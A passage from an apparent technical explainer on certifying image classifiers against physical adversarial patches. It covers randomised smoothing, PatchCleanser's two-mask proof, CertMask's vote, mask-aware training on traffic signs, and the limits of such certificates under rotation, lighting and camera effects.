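Testing a score would require an evaluator to compute it for many classifiers, then print attacks against all of them and check whether the score had correctly ranked their resistance. The eyeglass trials covered four networks, too few for even a correlation of 0.94 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With ten networks, a correlation above about 0.63 would be significant. Until someone runs such a test, a good score is a reason to examine a classifier further, but it is not evidence that the classifier resists physical attacks.

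### Randomised smoothing

A certificate is a proof that the classifier labels a particular input correctly and that no change in a stated set alters that label. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that have a certificate. The exact search over phishing records described earlier provides this kind of proof, but it was possible only because each record had 30 fields with three possible values each, so images need other methods.

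Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one that is easier to reason about. It adds random noise to every pixel value, runs the classifier many times, and returns the label that comes up most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the correct label comes up with probability at least p₁ and every other label with probability at most p₂. Then no change with an L2 norm below

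R = (σ/2) · [ z(p₁) − z(p₂) ]

can alter the smoothed label. Here z is the function from signal detection theory that turns a share into a position on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The formula holds because a small change to the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. A change of length 0.5 shifts it by one standard deviation. In the worst case, the correct label's position on the normal curve falls by one, from 1.28 to 0.28, which leaves it a probability of 61%. The rival's position rises from −1.28 to −0.28, or 39%, so the correct label still wins. At a length of 0.64 both could reach 50%, so the proof guarantees nothing from that length on. The proof uses nothing about the network except the two probabilities, so gradient masking can't invalidate it.

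Evaluators have to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the earlier calculation for zero failures applies again. If 300 noisy copies all get the correct label, p₁ is at least 99% with 95% confidence, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.16. With 100,000 copies and no errors, the radius is still only about 2.0.

Printed glasses are far outside such a radius. Frames that cover 6.5% of a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels take up about 3,260 pixels, or 9,780 colour values. If each value changes by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the L2 norm is

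√(9,780 × 0.3²) = 29.7,

which is 46 times the radius of 0.64. The certificate would cover frames whose colours differ from the original by one step out of 255 (a norm of 0.39) but not by two (0.78). More noise doesn't solve the problem. To reach 29.7 with 100,000 perfect copies, σ would have to exceed 7, and noise of that size on values between 0 and 1 would leave nothing of the face.

Xin and colleagues showed that counting only harmful labels helps a little. If no label on the attacker's list comes up more than 1% of the time, the radius at which one of them could become the prediction rises from 0.64 to 0.90.

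### The two-mask test for patches

Proofs against patches suit physical attacks better, because they restrict where the attacker can change the image but allow any colours there. The best-known method, *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), covers parts of the image with blank squares, called masks, and works with any image classifier.

The masks must be placed so that, wherever a patch of the stated size lies, at least one mask covers it completely. For a patch p pixels wide and masks that start every s pixels, *PatchCURE* (2023) gives the required mask width as p + s − 1. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures 32 pixels wide, patches 5 pixels wide and masks that start every 5 pixels, so each mask is 9 pixels wide. This is wide enough because some mask always starts at most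 4 pixels before the patch, and 4 + 5 = 9. The same holds vertically, so a grid of 6 × 6 = 36 masks is enough.

To label an image, the defence follows three steps:

1. Apply each mask alone and record the label. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
2. If they don't, find the most common label and examine each mask that gave a different one. Keep that mask on and add every other mask in turn. If the label never changes, return it.
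3. If no dissenting mask passes this check, return the most common label.

The evaluator certifies a clean image by applying each mask alone and every pair of masks, a total of 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 combinations. If the classifier gives the correct label every time, no patch of the stated size can make the defence return a wrong label.

To see why, suppose an attacker adds a patch to a certified image, and call the mask that hides the patch M. With M applied to both, the patched and clean images are identical, so the label is correct whatever second mask the defence adds. If all 36 labels agree, they match M's label and are correct. If they disagree, any mask that gives a wrong label fails the check in step 2, because adding M brings back the correct label. M itself passes that check if the correct label is in the minority. If the correct label is the most common one, every minority mask fails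 and step 3 returns the correct label. This holds even if the attacker knows how the defence works.

### How much researchers can certify

The table compares results from 2025 and 2026 with those for PatchCleanser, which *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still calls the state of the art for single-label classifiers. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports the same ImageNet figures for PatchCleanser. CertMask is a newer method from Lyu, Lin and colleagues (*CertMask*, 2025).

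| Defence | Pictures | Patch, share of image | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask, as claimed | ImageNet | 2% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| PatchCleanser | Small photographs, ten classes | 2.4% | 98.7% | 89.1% |
| CertMask, as claimed | Small photographs, ten classes | 2.4% | 98.8% | 96.4% |
| PatchCleanser, ordinary training | Traffic signs | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
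| PatchCleanser, mask-aware training | Traffic signs | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

CertMask uses one round of masks, placed so that exactly k of them hide any given patch. If the classifier's labels for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one. The theorems in the main text prove that the masks cover the patch but not that the vote returns the correct label, and the rule as described seems open to attack. Suppose there are 30 masks and six hide the patch. An attacker might design a patch that leaves one of the other 24 masked images correctly labelled and turns the remaining 23 to the same wrong label. The correct label then has seven votes instead of six, so the defence returns the wrong label, which has 23. PatchCleanser applies a second mask to prevent this. CertMask's figures are better read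 as claims than as proven accuracy unless there is also a proof for the vote.

On traffic signs, networks trained in the ordinary way received almost no certificates, because a single mask can hide the digits. Saxena and colleagues found that masks at the border of the picture caused errors about 3% of the time on a smaller network, while the four central masks caused errors 50% to 59% of the time. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test got a certificate. They then trained the networks on pictures covered by random pairs of the same masks, favouring the centre, and certified accuracy rose to 53.5% on the smaller network and 60.0% on the larger one. This training does not affect the proof. But the networks must rely more on whatever the masks leave visible, and if some of that is background, the result may not carry over to other roads.

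The same study gives both a lower and an upper limit on accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy is the lower limit, as *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) points out, and accuracy against an actual attack is the upper limit. The larger network with mask-aware training and masking had a certified accuracy of 60.0% and kept 85.7% accuracy against digital patches, so its accuracy against the worst patch lies between those two figures. The gap is wide partly because the attack was weak. Saxena and colleagues computed each patch against the network without its defence, at one random position. They also trained each network only once and tested 2,000 of the 12,630 available pictures.

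These certificates cover clean test images, which is what an evaluator needs before deployment. An operator might also want to know whether the label of an incoming picture is safe. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that earlier masking methods can't certify a picture once a patch has changed the label that the undefended classifier gives it. The mask that hides the patch restores the original label, which breaks the agreement that a certificate requires. Their method applies up to four masks at once and assumes that an incoming picture is either clean or carries one patch. By their measure, its certified accuracy is 35.1% on ImageNet pictures with patches 16 pixels wide.

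### Rotation, light and camera movement

A classifier must also give a sign the same label when the light or the viewpoint changes, and a proof can cover some of these changes too.

Uniform brightness is the easiest case. The evaluator adds the same random amount to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.2, say, instead of separate noise to each. Two brightness shifts in a row are equivalent to a single shift, so the smoothing formula applies to the size of the shift. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the label is guaranteed not to change for any shift up to 0.1 × 2.56 = 0.26, provided nothing clips the pixel values. On a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, such a shift has an L2 norm of about 99, more than three times that of the glasses. The guarantee can cover such a large change because it applies only to uniform brightness shifts.

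Rotations don't combine as neatly, because a computer recalculates every pixel each time it turns a picture, so turning twice by 5 degrees gives slightly different values from turning once by 10. An evaluator can test a grid of angles and use an L2 certificate to cover the angles in between. Suppose the picture provably changes by at most 8 units of L2 distance per degree. Testing every tenth of a degree puts every angle within 0.05 degrees of a tested one, and so every rotated picture within 0.4 units of a tested picture. If each tested picture has a certified radius of 0.64, the certificates cover the whole range. From −10 to +10 degrees, this takes 201 tests.

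Camera movement is harder to describe because near objects shift more in the picture than distant ones when a camera moves sideways. A proof therefore needs the distance to everything in view. This is manageable for a flat sign, but the trees behind it shift by different amounts.

All these proofs concern an untouched sign. To cover a sticker seen from many angles, the evaluator has to combine the proofs, for instance by running the two-mask test on a smoothed classifier at each angle on the grid. This is valid because masking two pictures the same way can't increase the distance between them. But with 666 mask combinations, 201 angles and 1,000 noisy copies, it takes about 134 million runs of the network for a single sign.

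### Guarantees over a distribution of conditions

V averages over viewing conditions drawn from a stated range. An evaluator can bound this average by sampling, which is weaker than proving a result for every condition.

The evaluator photographs untouched signs under conditions drawn at random from that range and runs the two-mask test on each photograph. If a photograph gets a certificate, no sticker of the stated size could have worked in that view. This holds even for an attacker who could use a different sticker for each view, so it also holds for a real attacker, who has to choose one. The share of photographs without a certificate is therefore an upper limit on V, apart from sampling error.

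Suppose 240 of 400 independent photographs get a certificate. The uncertified share of the sample is 40%, and with 95% confidence the true share is at most about 44%. If all of 300 photographs got a certificate, the true share would be below 1% with the same confidence. The calculation is the same as for 300 failed attacks, but the certificates cover every sticker of that size, including ones nobody has designed yet.

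The guarantee holds only for the range of conditions sampled, so photographs taken on summer afternoons support no claim about winter evenings. It also assumes that conditions occur at random, but an attacker may be able to wait for fog or put the sticker on the sign in the worst light. If the attacker controls a condition, the evaluator has to use the worst case for that condition, as with the choice of sticker.

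### Changes outside the proof

The patches in the traffic-sign study are 5/32 as wide as the picture. If a sign 60 centimetres wide fills the picture, a patch would be a sticker about 9 centimetres wide, or 6.6 if the sticker has to fit inside the square at any rotation. The proof doesn't cover larger stickers, two separate stickers, or light projected over the whole sign. According to Zhou and colleagues, a masking defence against two patches needs up to four masks at a time. With 36 masks to choose from, this raises the number of combinations from 666 to 66,711, and fewer signs could be certified with that much of each sign hidden. Defending against glasses would require masks shaped like the frames. The proof allows these, but they hide the area around the eyes.

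The camera can also break the proof's assumption that every pixel outside the patch stays unchanged. Errors in the printed colours don't matter, because the proof allows any colours inside the patch. But a bright sticker may cause the camera to darken the whole picture, and blur, sharpening and JPEG compression spread the sticker's edges into neighbouring pixels. Slightly larger masks can cover the spread at the edges but not a change in exposure, so the evaluator would have to measure how large that change gets and include it in the set of changes the proof covers.

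No certificate establishes whether people would notice an attack. A proof needs a mathematically exact set of changes, and nobody has an exact definition of "inconspicuous". If a similarity score such as SSIM defined the set, the proof would miss inconspicuous changes that the score wrongly rates as visible, and an attacker could use those. It is safer to prove the result for a larger set that contains every inconspicuous change of the relevant kind. For example, a proof that covers all stickers of a given size also covers the ones people would overlook.

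Covering the larger set lowers certified accuracy. In the comparison by Lyu and colleagues, PatchCleanser certified 66.4% of ImageNet pictures against patches covering 1% of the image, 62.1% at 2% and 59.0% at 3%. Some of the uncertified pictures may be vulnerable only to patches that anyone would spot, and others may not be vulnerable to any patch. Certified accuracy may therefore make a classifier at a guarded entrance look much weaker than it is.
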